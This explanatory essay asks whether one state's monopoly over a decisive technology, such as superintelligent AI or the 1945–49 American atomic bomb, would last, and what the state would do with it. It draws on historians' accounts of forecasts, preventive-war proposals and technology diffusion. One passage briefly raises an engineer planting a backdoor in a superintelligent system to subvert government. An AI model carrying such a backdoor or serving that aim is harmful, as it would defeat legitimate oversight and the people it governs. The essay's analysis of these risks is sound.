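# Would a global state monopoly over a powerful technology be stable, and what would it lead to?

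## What does it mean for one state to monopolise a powerful technology?

A state has a technological monopoly when it alone can make and use a technology and no other state can soon obtain it. The United States had one over the atomic bomb between 1945 and 1949. Some researchers and officials now expect a single country to gain one over advanced artificial intelligence. This has revived the question of whether a monopoly over a technology that decides wars and economic contests would last, and what a government would do with it while it lasted.

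Historians, international relations scholars, philosophers and AI researchers have all studied parts of this question. They often use the same words, especially "stable", to mean different things, so we need to clarify the terms before looking at the evidence.

### Why AI has revived the question

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that it could exceed humans by as much as humans exceed frogs or fieldmice. The hypothesised route from AGI to superintelligence is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over the research that improves AI, the improved systems do that research better, and progress becomes very fast. AI might also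 contribute by helping to design and mass-produce better chips. Rendall and colleagues think the heavy use of AI coding agents in AI engineering is arguably an early stage of this process.

In a 2023 survey, 2,778 experts collectively gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Forecast dates have since moved considerably earlier, and many people now expect AGI within a decade.

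For a state seeking a monopoly on superintelligence, whether AI can speed up its own development matters more than when superintelligence arrives. The atomic bomb gave the United States a weapon but couldn't do further research, and the American monopoly ended when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Superintelligence might do the physics and engineering itself. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes it as a way to speed up all later military innovation, and compares a nation that alone possessed it to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into schools, including one it calls the "dominance doctrine". Adherents of this doctrine expect that once AI does the AI research, the leader's systems will improve faster than anyone else's, so that even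 a small lead will keep widening until nobody can close it. They expect the leader to then develop weapons that neutralise its opponents' defences at little cost.

If that happened, Rendall and colleagues write, one state could take international relations "from anarchy to hierarchy". Anarchy here means a world of states with no government above them. The idea has reached official Washington. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, named after the wartime project that built the atomic bomb. The idea also has many doubters. Some of those cited by Rendall and colleagues point out that even the most brilliant idea still has to go through procurement and production, while others expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived.

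### What a monopoly is not

A lead is easily mistaken for a monopoly. A state with a lead has a better version of something that others also have, or will have before long. With the atomic bomb the difference was clear, because a state either had a working one or did not. AI capability is a matter of degree, so having the best model, as somebody nearly always does, is easily confused with being the only one to have the technology. The idea of a monopoly over AI makes sense only if some level of capability decides contests and only one state has reached it.

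In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that reaching such a level first would achieve what advocates of racing hope. They argue that very advanced AI might well overwhelm a rival with today's systems but still fail against one whose systems are only slightly behind. They also suspect that slow progress in robotics would hold back the manufacture of new weapons, at least in the short term, however good the designs.

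Unipolarity describes the overall distribution of power, not the ownership of any one technology. In *Unrest Assured* (2011), the political scientist Nuno Monteiro gives it three features. First, there are many legally equal states, which distinguishes unipolarity from empire. Second, the strongest state cannot control the conduct of all the others, so the system remains anarchic. Third, there is only one great power. If that power became able to direct the external behaviour of all the other states, Monteiro would call it a hegemon and the system a hierarchy.

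A technological monopoly and unipolarity, in which there is only one great power, have each existed without the other. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had the bomb, but Monteiro does not count it as a unipole in those years because the Soviet Union had unquestioned conventional superiority on the Eurasian landmass. Monteiro does consider the United States the sole great power after the Cold War, but it had no nuclear monopoly. By 2011 eight other states had nuclear weapons, and each had a plausible chance of avoiding defeat if the United States attacked it.

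A decisive strategic advantage is stronger than any of these. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the phrase for a lead in technology and other strengths large enough to allow complete world domination. A monopoly may or may not provide such a lead. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider a case in which only the United States has powerful AI, but its adversaries have nuclear weapons. To dominate them, the United States would have to reduce the expected harm from their retaliation below a disastrous level, which would require a set of demanding technical conditions to hold. Patell and Guest think it "not at all clear" that such an advantage is possible.

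Patell and Guest define a decisive advantage more strictly than Bostrom does, as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to sustain that position indefinitely. Because this definition includes permanence, one can't sensibly ask whether a decisive advantage would last. Bostrom's looser definition leaves that question open, and Patell and Guest themselves return to it when they write that adversaries might expect an American advantage to be only temporary.

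Hendrycks and colleagues draw a similar distinction in different terms. They call it "subnuclear dominance" when a state can subdue adversaries without disturbing nuclear deterrence. A state with a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure would be one example, since the victim could still launch its missiles. They use "strategic monopoly" only for an advantage that upends the nuclear balance and leaves rivals at the holder's mercy. The second term is unfortunate, because a state could be the only one with superintelligence, and so a monopolist in the ordinary sense, but still have only subnuclear dominance.

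### Bostrom's singleton

The singleton is at the far end of the scale. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Its powers include preventing any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and exerting effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

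A singleton could be a world government, whether a dictatorship or a democratic republic, but Bostrom also allows for a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, and even for a moral code. Suppose that followers of the code give one another preferential treatment. Once enough people follow it, holdouts gain by joining, and if the code is prescriptive enough to coordinate conduct across the whole world, the code and its adherents together count as the "agency". A singleton could also contain a great variety of people and groups pursuing their own ends, much as a liberal democracy does. All these forms of singleton could solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, that many independent powers may be unable to solve.

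A state can hold a technological monopoly without being close to a singleton. In 1946 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, but it did not prevent the Soviet Union from building a bomb, and it did not levy taxes or draw borders in most of the world. Bostrom thinks a monopoly could grow into a singleton, because an agency with a decisive lead from a technological breakthrough could use that lead to stop others from catching up. But the state would have to want to stop everyone else, which having the technology does not guarantee, and nuclear-armed countries would have to be unable to resist. It would then have to police the whole world for as long as the arrangement was to continue.

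### What would count as stable

The international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz defined the stability of an international system in 1964 as both its durability and how peacefully adjustments occur within it. He later dropped peace from the definition, and in 1993 he said it had been a mistake to combine the two. William Wohlforth included peace again in 1999. Monteiro, who describes these changes in a footnote, avoided the word "stability" and wrote about durability and peace separately.

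Durability is the sense that matters for whether a monopoly would last, and even that covers three quite different questions.

- **Diffusion:** do other states acquire the technology? They may copy it, steal it, buy it or invent it independently. The American atomic monopoly ended this way.
- **Challenge:** do rivals overturn the monopoly? They can do this without ever having the technology themselves, through sabotage or through a preventive war, meaning a war started now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Hendrycks and colleagues expect any aggressive bid for AI dominance to provoke sabotage, from cyberattacks up to strikes on data centres.
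- **Internal control:** does the holder's own government remain in charge? After a coup the technology would still be in the same country and every foreign rival might be as weak as before, but someone else would be giving the orders.

Discussions of an AI race often skip the question of internal control, but Amadori and colleagues note that a state that "won" might fail to maintain it, especially if it were a democracy. Whoever controlled a superintelligent system could subvert the existing political and military authorities. That person could be the head of government, or an engineer who had planted a backdoor in the system.

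A monopoly has to survive on all three counts, and measures that protect it on one can weaken it on another. Monteiro's later book, *Theory of Unipolar Politics*, gives an example from ordinary power politics. A dominant state that tries to contain rising powers' economic growth, rather than accommodate it, gives them more reason to build up their forces, and so can provoke the challenge it was trying to prevent.

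Whether a monopoly would be good is a separate question from whether it would last. Wohlforth argued that a unipolar world is both durable and peaceful. Monteiro agrees that it can be durable but denies that it is peaceful. By his count in *Unrest Assured*, the United States was at war for thirteen of the first twenty-two years after the Cold War. Bostrom likewise says that singletons could be good, bad or neutral, and a bad one is worrying because it might last. When an ordinary state stagnates or turns cruel, other states can overtake it or intervene, some of its people can leave, and reformers can point to a better example abroad. These remedies would not be available under a bad singleton, because no state would be outside its control.

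Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, call a concentration of power extreme when AI lets a few actors severely disempower most people and the resulting order "cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed". They too treat durability as part of the harm. But a short-lived monopoly could also do terrible damage, particularly if it ended in a war, so instability is not a point in its favour.

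### Where AI stands in December 2026

No state has a monopoly over advanced AI, but several companies in the United States have the lead. According to the research group Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from late 2026, puts the gap at six to seven months and adds perhaps two more, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months before release. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported on 27 November that the gap could grow to nine months. On the index it used, the best public American model scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47, with models from other American companies in between.

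The gap looks smaller on other measures. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at only 3% in autumn 2026, based on a benchmark where DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4. This need not contradict estimates of the gap in months, because a two-point difference on one test cannot be converted into months of development, which is the measure relevant to how soon a rival could obtain what the leader has.

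80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* explains that most of the Chinese companies also publish their best models for anyone to download. It puts those models about level with American ones from six and a half months earlier. So nobody has exclusive possession of models roughly as capable as last spring's best.

The hardware is much more concentrated, though no single government controls it. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. All four companies are American. But the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, so the American position depends on factories in Taiwan, which China claims.

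Patell and Guest argue that a state can have a monopoly even when private companies build the systems, because the government can buy strategic capabilities from them, as military contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI already show. They add that the government may develop closer ties with the companies in future. Foreign governments may assume these ties are close whether or not they are. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

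It is much harder to say how large the American lead would have to become before it counted as a monopoly. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be to feel able to slow down, and says nobody had a clear answer.

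## What did the United States do when it alone had the atomic bomb?

The American atomic monopoly lasted a little over four years, from the first nuclear test, in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, to the first Soviet test, on 29 August 1949. Most American experts and officials had predicted it would last longer. It is the clearest case on record of one state holding a weapon that many people expected to decide wars. The United States planned for an atomic war with the Soviet Union but did not start one, and the monopoly helped it less in negotiations than it had hoped.

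Some senior officials expected from the beginning that the monopoly would end. In April 1945, Secretary of War Henry Stimson told President Harry Truman in *Memorandum discussed with the President* (Stimson, 1945) that no other country could reach the American position for some years, but that the United States was practically certain to lose sole control eventually. People disagreed about how soon that would happen.

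### The forecasts of a Soviet bomb

In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the historian Michael Gordin compares the predictions that American generals, scientists and politicians made. These are some of them.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Time needed | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project | September 1945 | 7 to 10 years at a normal peacetime pace | 1952–55 |
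| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | 6 years | 1951 |
| Groves again | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years, if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy | 1960–65 |
| Arthur Vandenberg, Republican senator | December 1945 | Perhaps 2 years | Late 1947 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 5 years | 1951 |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | May 1948 | At least 4 years | 1952 or later; 1970 would not have surprised him |
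| CIA | September 1948 | About 2 to 5 years | Mid-1950 at the earliest, mid-1953 probably |

The CIA made its forecast only eleven months before the Soviet test, and even the earliest date it gave was later than the actual test. Vandenberg's guess of two years was too short, but it was close to the Soviet government's own schedule. According to the historian David Holloway, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, the test came twenty months after the target date Moscow set in 1946. Within six months of making his guess, Vandenberg had changed it to "not more than five years", in line with other people's estimates.

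These numbers mattered for policy because the longer someone expected the Soviets to take, the less reason they had to hurry into an agreement. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had led American science during the war, wanted a free exchange of information within an international organisation. OSTI's *International Control*, from the Energy Department's history of the Manhattan Project, contrasts their position with Groves's contention that the Soviets would need twenty years to build a bomb.

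### Why the best-informed people were furthest out

People with more access to secret information tended to give longer and less accurate estimates of how long the Soviet Union would take to build a bomb. Gordin explains this partly by what each group thought was difficult about making one. The physicists thought it was the physics, and many of them had met leading Soviet physicists between the wars and thought them capable of working it out. Groves, an engineer who had built the Pentagon, thought the main obstacle was industrial, since a country had to find uranium, isolate the fissile part (less than 1% of the natural ore) or make plutonium from the rest, and organise an enormous construction effort. He also had a low opinion of Soviet engineers.

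His view influenced official planning. In early 1946, after consulting Groves, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's planners wrote *Guidance as to the Military Implications of a United Nations Commission*. In their view, the secret lay mainly in industrial "know how" and good American management. They thought a determined great power would need five to seven years to build atomic bombs if the most advanced industrial countries helped it with specialised equipment, and fifteen to twenty if they did not.

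Groves had another reason for confidence, which few of the other forecasters knew about. Through the Combined Development Trust, he had gained control of 97% of the world's known uranium, most of it from the Belgian Congo. This significantly hampered the Soviet project, but there was more uranium to be found. Before the war it had few uses apart from making a yellow pigment, so hardly anyone had looked for it. Once governments began to prospect seriously, they found that it was reasonably plentiful.

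Groves also seems to have left espionage out of his estimates, although he knew more about it than the other forecasters did. Several well-placed Soviet agents inside the Manhattan Project supplied significant details of the American work. The United States had no agents in the Soviet Union. In 1949 the CIA began training former Soviet citizens to parachute in, but the Soviet authorities arrested and shot almost all of them.

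Gordin thinks everyone failed to account for Stalin. Groves concluded that the devastated Soviet economy could not build a nuclear industry under normal circumstances. But Stalin could make an impoverished population go without, send prospectors across Central Asia and strip factories from Central and Eastern Europe, all while keeping a large army mobilised. Gordin gives the physicists little credit for their more accurate predictions. They had largely ignored the obstacles Groves pointed to, which were real and slowed the Soviet project more than anything else, but state terror made that omission matter less than it otherwise would have.

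The forecasts looked more reliable than they were because so many of them agreed on five years. Few forecasters specified whether they meant five years until the Soviets understood the design, tested a bomb, or had enough bombs and aircraft to attack American cities. People who said five years in 1945 were also still saying five years in 1947. Gordin compares these forecasts to predictions of AGI and thinks forecasters in the 1940s had the easier problem, because they were watching one rival try to build one device that the Americans already knew how to make.

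The use of the bomb also shortened the monopoly. Holloway describes the Soviet project as small until August 1945. Stalin took the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki as a move against the Soviet Union, and two weeks after Hiroshima he signed a decree that turned the project into a crash programme. If a monopoly gives a rival a reason to work harder, it will end sooner than one would estimate from the rival's current effort.

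### A small and neglected arsenal

For most of its monopoly, the United States had few atomic bombs. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) lists two bombs for 1945, nine for 1946, 13 for 1947, 50 for 1948 and 170 for 1949. The early counts may overstate what was ready for use, because bombs needed lengthy assembly first. In April 1947 the United States probably had parts for about seven bombs and no complete weapon.

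The United States could have had more bombs. In July 1945 the army expected to have about three ready in September and perhaps seven in December, but the program declined after the Japanese surrender. Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, the official history of the Atomic Energy Commission (the civilian agency that took over from the army), describes Los Alamos in early 1947 as a shell of the wartime laboratory. Most of the well-known scientists had left in 1945, the buildings were dilapidated, and some advisers wondered whether to move the work elsewhere. Uranium ore was also scarce. The main Congo mine was expected to exhaust its upper levels in 1947 and might then have to close for a year while the owners sank a new shaft, and Britain had insisted on taking half of the recent deliveries.

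Some officials considered stopping bomb production. *Weekly document 14 Tolman on the immediate cessation of bomb manufacture 1946* (2012) discusses a classified analysis from October 1946 by Richard Tolman, an adviser on atomic policy. Tolman objected, among other things, that stopping with great publicity and then having to start again would damage international relations. Within a few years, nobody with influence would have raised the idea. The air force, by contrast, wanted more bombs. *Atomic Bomb Production* (Groves and Norstad, 1945) contains correspondence about a draft air force study of how many bombs national security required, a number Groves thought excessive.

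Most of the government did not know how few atomic bombs the country had, because the number was secret. Until early 1947 only Groves and a few of his staff knew it. When the commission's scientific advisers asked that February, they had to close their notebooks while a commissioner recited the figures. Truman learned the figures in April, and Hewlett and Duncan call the news shocking. The memorandum he approved that month had blanks in place of the numbers, which David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, gave orally.

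Getting the bombs to their targets was another problem. Jacob Battle's *Atomic Cowboys* (2026) counts 22 aircraft able to carry them in 1947, all B-29s without the range to reach some Soviet targets and return. Air force leaders quietly accepted that some crews would have to fly one way. Strategic Air Command, which was to carry out the attack, had no access to the bombs because the Atomic Energy Commission kept them. Its target folders were often out of date, so crews might not have found the factories they were supposed to destroy. A 1947 war plan called Broiler called for dropping 34 bombs on 24 cities, including seven on Moscow, with enough left over to repeat the attack. Planners assumed that at least 100 bombs would be available, but the commission had only about 50 by the middle of 1948.

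### Proposals for preventive war

Several people nonetheless argued that the United States should use its advantage while it had one. Groves, among the earliest, wrote a memorandum in January 1946 called "Our Army of the Future". It said that a truly realistic United States would let only firm and trusted allies make atomic weapons, and would destroy any other country's capacity to make them before that country became a threat. He seems to have doubted that his own country was realistic enough to do this. In June he sent the memorandum to the American delegation about to negotiate international control of atomic energy. Admiral William Leahy, Truman's chief of staff, gave the delegation milder advice. He thought the monopoly should help in negotiating peace treaties, and that the United States should accept no limit on making bombs until inspection had been shown to work.

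Between 1945 and 1948, the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued at various times that the Western powers should press the Soviet Union to accept international control of atomic weapons, and threaten war if it refused. He hoped that Moscow would give way, but acknowledged in a 1959 television interview that a government making such a threat has to be prepared to carry it out. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a Pentagon study, lists Winston Churchill and Russell among those who saw a case for dealing with Stalin's Soviet Union before the monopoly ended.

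Support for preventive war within the American armed forces went further than the official record of restraint suggests. Gian Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, shows how officers arrived at the idea from the theory of air power. They reasoned that no defence could stop every bomber, so the surest protection was to destroy the enemy's bombers and factories first. Because Americans disliked the idea of striking first, advocates described preventive war as defence. General Orvil Anderson wrote in an official study of the bombing of Japan that an enemy who built a force intended for America's destruction had already committed an act of war. Admiral Ralph Ofstie urged a preventive war that relied heavily on nuclear weapons in a classified memorandum of April 1948.

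The proposal that came closest to official policy came from the board that evaluated the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini (Operation Crossroads). The board, led by Karl Compton, brother of the physicist in the table, concluded in December 1947 that the country must revise its "traditional attitudes" about what counted as aggression and be ready to attack before an enemy could do significant damage. The Joint Chiefs agreed that Truman should consider this. They bracketed the relevant paragraphs for him and noted that the decision was political. James Forrestal, the secretary of defence, pointed out in a covering letter that the change would need legislation making it the president's duty to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent an attack.

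Truman did not adopt preventive war. He wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." He and others later described the period as one of deterrence, and the historian Russell Weigley also thought that deterrence became American policy soon after August 1945. Gentile accepts that preventive war never became policy but disputes this description. The war plans he examined were for winning a war by destroying Soviet industry, and the planners regarded deterrence as a welcome extra.

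Scholars disagree about how much support preventive war had. Bernard Brodie, one of the first theorists of nuclear strategy, wrote in 1959 that before 1950 it had been a "live issue" among a very small minority of Americans. Gentile finds support among senior officers and officials, which makes the minority's small size less reassuring. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1989), argued that preventive-war thinking was widespread in the early nuclear age, and that worry about a shrinking lead influenced American strategy from 1949 to 1954. The two accounts conflict less than they first appear to, because Brodie was counting committed advocates, while Trachtenberg was describing a concern shared by many people who did not want to start a war.

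### Why no government acted on them

The shortage of bombs is an obvious explanation. A committee of officers reported in May 1949 that attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry, but would not defeat the country and might make its people more willing to fight. Those attacks would have used far more bombs than the United States had in 1946.

But before 1947 almost nobody knew how scarce the bombs were, so scarcity can't explain their restraint. Groves did know, and he still wrote his memorandum. The arsenal was also small partly because of restraint, since a government that intended to attack would hardly have let Los Alamos decay. The shortage also ended. The Department of Energy lists 438 bombs for 1951 and 1,169 for 1953. The Soviet Union, according to Holloway, had enough plutonium for its second and third bombs only in the last two months of 1949. For several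 years after the monopoly ended, the United States was much better able to carry out an atomic attack than it had been during the monopoly, and it still did not launch one.

The Soviet army is a better explanation because it was present throughout the monopoly. Battle reports that in 1948 the Soviet Union had 175 divisions and its Eastern European allies another 75, against fewer than 20 American and Western European ones. American planners expected the Soviets to overrun much of Western Europe whatever happened to Soviet cities. A plan that the Joint Chiefs approved in December 1949 assumed that the Western allies would lose the continent, hold Britain and North Africa, and fight their way back as they had in 1944. Soviet planners seem to have expected a similar war. A preventive attack would therefore have risked a Soviet invasion of the countries that the United States was trying to protect.

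A war against the Soviet Union would also have required Americans to mobilise again just after they had come home. The first war plan, called Pincher, provided for an invasion after the bombing. By 1947 the air force had shrunk from 230 groups to 55, of which only two were operationally effective. Truman kept cutting the military budget, and in late 1948 he refused to raise it because he feared that appearing to rearm would provoke Moscow into war. This is good evidence that he did not want to prepare for war, but weaker evidence about the public, which might have accepted war after a serious Soviet provocation.

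*Historical Trends on Preemption* gives the most weight to morality, particularly a strong American aversion to starting wars. Truman was also horrified by the bomb itself. His commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, wrote in his diary that Truman told the cabinet on 10 August 1945, the day after Nagasaki, that he had stopped the atomic bombing because the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. The notes published with *Groves to Marshall on third atomic bomb (with reply)* (1945) quote the entry. When Anderson publicly recommended preventive war in 1950, the air force chief of staff, General Hoyt Vandenberg, removed him from his command.

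The moral objection had limits. Truman continued to defend the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and Broiler treated the suffering of Soviet civilians as a bonus. The objection was mainly to starting a war. Anderson and the Crossroads board had already found a way round it by redefining what it meant to start one, but the objection held because Truman was not persuaded.

American officials probably felt less pressure to act because they believed the monopoly would last. Those who took the CIA's date of 1953 seriously had no reason to think in 1948 that they were running out of time. The two best-known public calls for preventive war were Anderson's interview and a speech by Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy. Both came in August 1950, after the Soviet test and the outbreak of the Korean War. Matthews said that the country should be willing even to start a war "to compel cooperation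 for peace".

Not everyone who expected the monopoly to end favoured war. The Joint Chiefs wrote in early 1946 that American pre-eminence would wane, and that the United States should use it to lead the way to international control before other countries had bombs. Many officials also saw no need for a war. The diplomat George Kennan thought Stalin was much less of an adventurer than Hitler, and the military's studies predicted that the Soviet Union would avoid a major conflict for several years.

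All these reasons pointed the same way, so no one can tell from the record exactly how much each one mattered. The Soviet army and the reluctance to start a war seem to me the most likely explanations, because both applied before and after 1949.

 Anyone who stresses the shortage of bombs has to explain why the restraint continued once there were plenty.

### What the monopoly was worth in negotiations

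Truman expected the bomb to help him in dealing with Stalin even if the United States did not use it. The first test of this expectation came in September 1945, when the American, Soviet and British foreign ministers met in London to discuss the postwar settlement. James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, reportedly told his Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, that he would pull an atomic bomb out of his hip pocket if Molotov did not stop stalling. Battle takes the remark as typical of a "wild west" attitude in the administration. The approach did not work. Holloway shows that Stalin feared American pressure and responded with what he called "tenacity and steadfastness", because he thought any concession would invite more demands. The talks on international control that began at the United Nations in 1946 also failed.

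The United States came closest to making a deliberate nuclear threat during the Berlin crisis of 1948. The Soviet Union had blocked the land routes to the western half of the city, and the Western powers were supplying it by air. In July Truman sent B-29s to Europe. This was the type of aircraft that had bombed Hiroshima, but these planes had not been modified to carry atomic bombs. Holloway interprets the move as a signal that the United States would defend Western Europe with nuclear weapons if necessary.

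The Soviets kept up the blockade until May 1949, so the bombers did not force a quick retreat. The bombers may have helped discourage Stalin from shooting down the transport planes or seizing the city, but he had other reasons to avoid a war, and the airlift was succeeding anyway. Stuart Symington, the secretary of the air force, was arguing for a larger share of the military budget when he maintained that only fear of atomic retaliation kept the Soviet Union from attacking.

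Historians differ on how useful the monopoly was. Battle calls American atomic power before 1950 largely a "paper tiger", because the United States was short of bombs, aircraft and usable plans. Holloway thinks the monopoly made Soviet leaders more cautious about war but also less willing to compromise, and gave the Americans the confidence to commit themselves to defending Western Europe in the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949. Holloway's account is more convincing, because the effect of a threat depends on what the other side believes, and counting B-29 bombers can't establish what Stalin believed. Even on his account, the monopoly helped the United States protect its allies more than it won concessions from the Soviet Union.

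The United States was not especially generous to those allies either. Britain had set aside its own project to join the American one and had helped pay for the uranium. After the war, American officials told the British that the new Atomic Energy Act prevented any exchange of technical information, and Truman denied having agreed to continue the exchange. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in October 1952.

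The case is therefore much better evidence about a partial advantage than about a complete one. The United States could have killed a great many people in the Soviet Union, but it couldn't have disarmed the country, occupied it or kept the Soviet army out of Western Europe. A state that could do those things at little risk would lack one of Truman's main reasons for restraint. If it were a dictatorship, it might also lack his other reasons, because a dictator would not have to ask a tired electorate to fight again or persuade a legislature to redefine aggression.

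Even in a democracy, willingness to use the bomb depended a lot on who was president. Truman did not seriously consider using it in Korea, although his officials studied the possibility. Dwight Eisenhower, who succeeded him in January 1953, told the National Security Council within weeks that it should consider using tactical atomic weapons there. In March he said that the taboo on using them would somehow have to be destroyed.

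## How long can one state keep a technology from others?

The American atomic monopoly lasted four years, somewhere in the middle of the historical range. The Soviet Union was the only country with satellites in orbit for about four months, while the United States was the only one flying stealth aircraft for more than thirty years. How long a monopoly lasts depends mostly on how much money, industry and organised skill a rival needs to copy the technology, and on whether the rival had already started work on its own version. AI is hard to place in this range because Chinese companies have been matching American models within months, but China is years behind in making the chips that run them.

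### How a technology gets out

Often the first thing to leak is that the technology works, since a government can hardly use a weapon or sell a product without revealing that it exists. Rivals then know that the problem can be solved and is worth spending money on. After Hiroshima, for example, Stalin ordered a crash programme to build an atomic bomb. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls this a "four minute mile" effect and finds it in AI too. After OpenAI released the first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, several other companies had one within months. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

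Published science also helps other states develop a technology, and sometimes a rival benefits more than the country that published it. In 1962 the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published a method for calculating how radar waves scatter from the edges of an object. Engineers at the American company Lockheed read a translation in the 1970s and used the method to design the first stealth aircraft.

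People who have worked with a technology know more about it than a spy can learn from stolen designs. Samuel Slater, who had apprenticed in an English cotton mill, sailed for New York in 1789, although British law forbade skilled textile workers to emigrate. He took no drawings, but by the end of 1790 he had spinning machines running in Rhode Island. Abdul Qadeer Khan worked on centrifuges for enriching uranium at a Dutch subcontractor in the 1970s, and took home to Pakistan his expertise, stolen designs and a list of the companies that made the parts.

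Sometimes the state that holds a technology sells it. In 1946 the British government approved the sale of Rolls-Royce Nene jet engines to the Soviet Union. Soviet engineers copied them, and the copies powered the MiG-15 fighters that British and American forces faced in Korea. Companies in friendly countries may also sell sensitive technology. In the early 1980s a Japanese and a Norwegian company sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines, and American officials blamed the sale for making Soviet submarines quieter.

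Governments also deliberately help allies acquire a technology, and may regret it later. The Soviet Union gave China extensive help with its nuclear programme in the late 1950s. It withdrew its specialists in 1960, but China tested a bomb four years later.

### What the holder can do about it

A state can hide the details of a technology's design more easily than its existence, and secrecy becomes harder to maintain the more the technology is used. The United States did not acknowledge its first stealth aircraft, the F-117, until 1988, five years after it entered service. In 1999 Serbian forces shot one down and kept the wreckage.

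Control of a scarce input works only while the input is scarce, as Groves found with uranium. A weakness of export bans is that the holder's own companies want to sell. The historian David Jeremy (1977) found in *Damming the Flood* that British laws failed to stop workers or machines from leaving. Parliament repealed the ban on skilled workers' emigration in 1824 and the ban on machinery exports in 1843, partly because machine makers wanted foreign customers.

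Sabotage can delay another state's progress. Stuxnet, a computer worm reportedly built by American and Israeli agencies, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them. Sabotage can also backfire. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) argues that the raid led Saddam Hussein to begin a larger and more secret weapons programme.

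The holder can also offer other states something in return for not acquiring the technology. The United States promised to defend West Germany, Japan and South Korea, which gave them less reason to want their own nuclear weapons. Such a bargain must remain worthwhile to the other state, because a country that could build a bomb when it signed usually still can.

### How long some monopolies lasted

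The last row of this table covers extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them.

| Technology | First holder | Attempts to keep it | Next holder | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water-powered cotton spinning | Britain, 1771 | Bans on skilled workers leaving (1718–1824) and on exporting cotton machinery (1774–1843) | A mill near Düsseldorf, 1783–84; United States, 1790 | About 12 years |
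| Hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Secrecy | Soviet Union, August 1953 (a partly thermonuclear bomb) or November 1955 (a full two-stage design) | 9 months or 3 years |
| Satellites | Soviet Union, October 1957 | Secrecy about the rocket | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Stealth aircraft | United States, 1983 | Secrecy; a ban on exporting the F-22 fighter | China, 2017 | About 34 years |
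| EUV machines | Netherlands, with American and German suppliers; in mass production of chips from 2019 | No exports to China | None yet; China has a prototype | 7 years so far |

The two shortest gaps had little to do with leaks. The United States was already preparing its own satellite when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and Soviet physicists had been working on a hydrogen bomb since the 1940s. The stealth gap might have been shorter if the Soviet Union had not collapsed eight years into it, when China was still too poor to take over as the main competitor.

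A group of allies holds the monopoly on EUV machines. The Netherlands could not make them without German optics and American light sources, and under pressure from Washington it refused to sell them to China. Chan (2026) told a US House committee that a laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype but is probably years from using it commercially.

### Why some technologies are harder to copy

Michael Horowitz (2010), in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, explained the variation by how much money and organisational change a technology requires. The money needed depends particularly on the cost of each unit and whether civilian industry makes anything similar. Organisational change means new training, careers and ways of fighting, which established armed forces often resist. Nuclear weapons are very expensive but need relatively little reorganisation, so a rich state that wants them can usually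 acquire them. Aircraft carriers need a great deal of both money and reorganisation. Britain had one with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but only a handful of navies can operate large carriers today.

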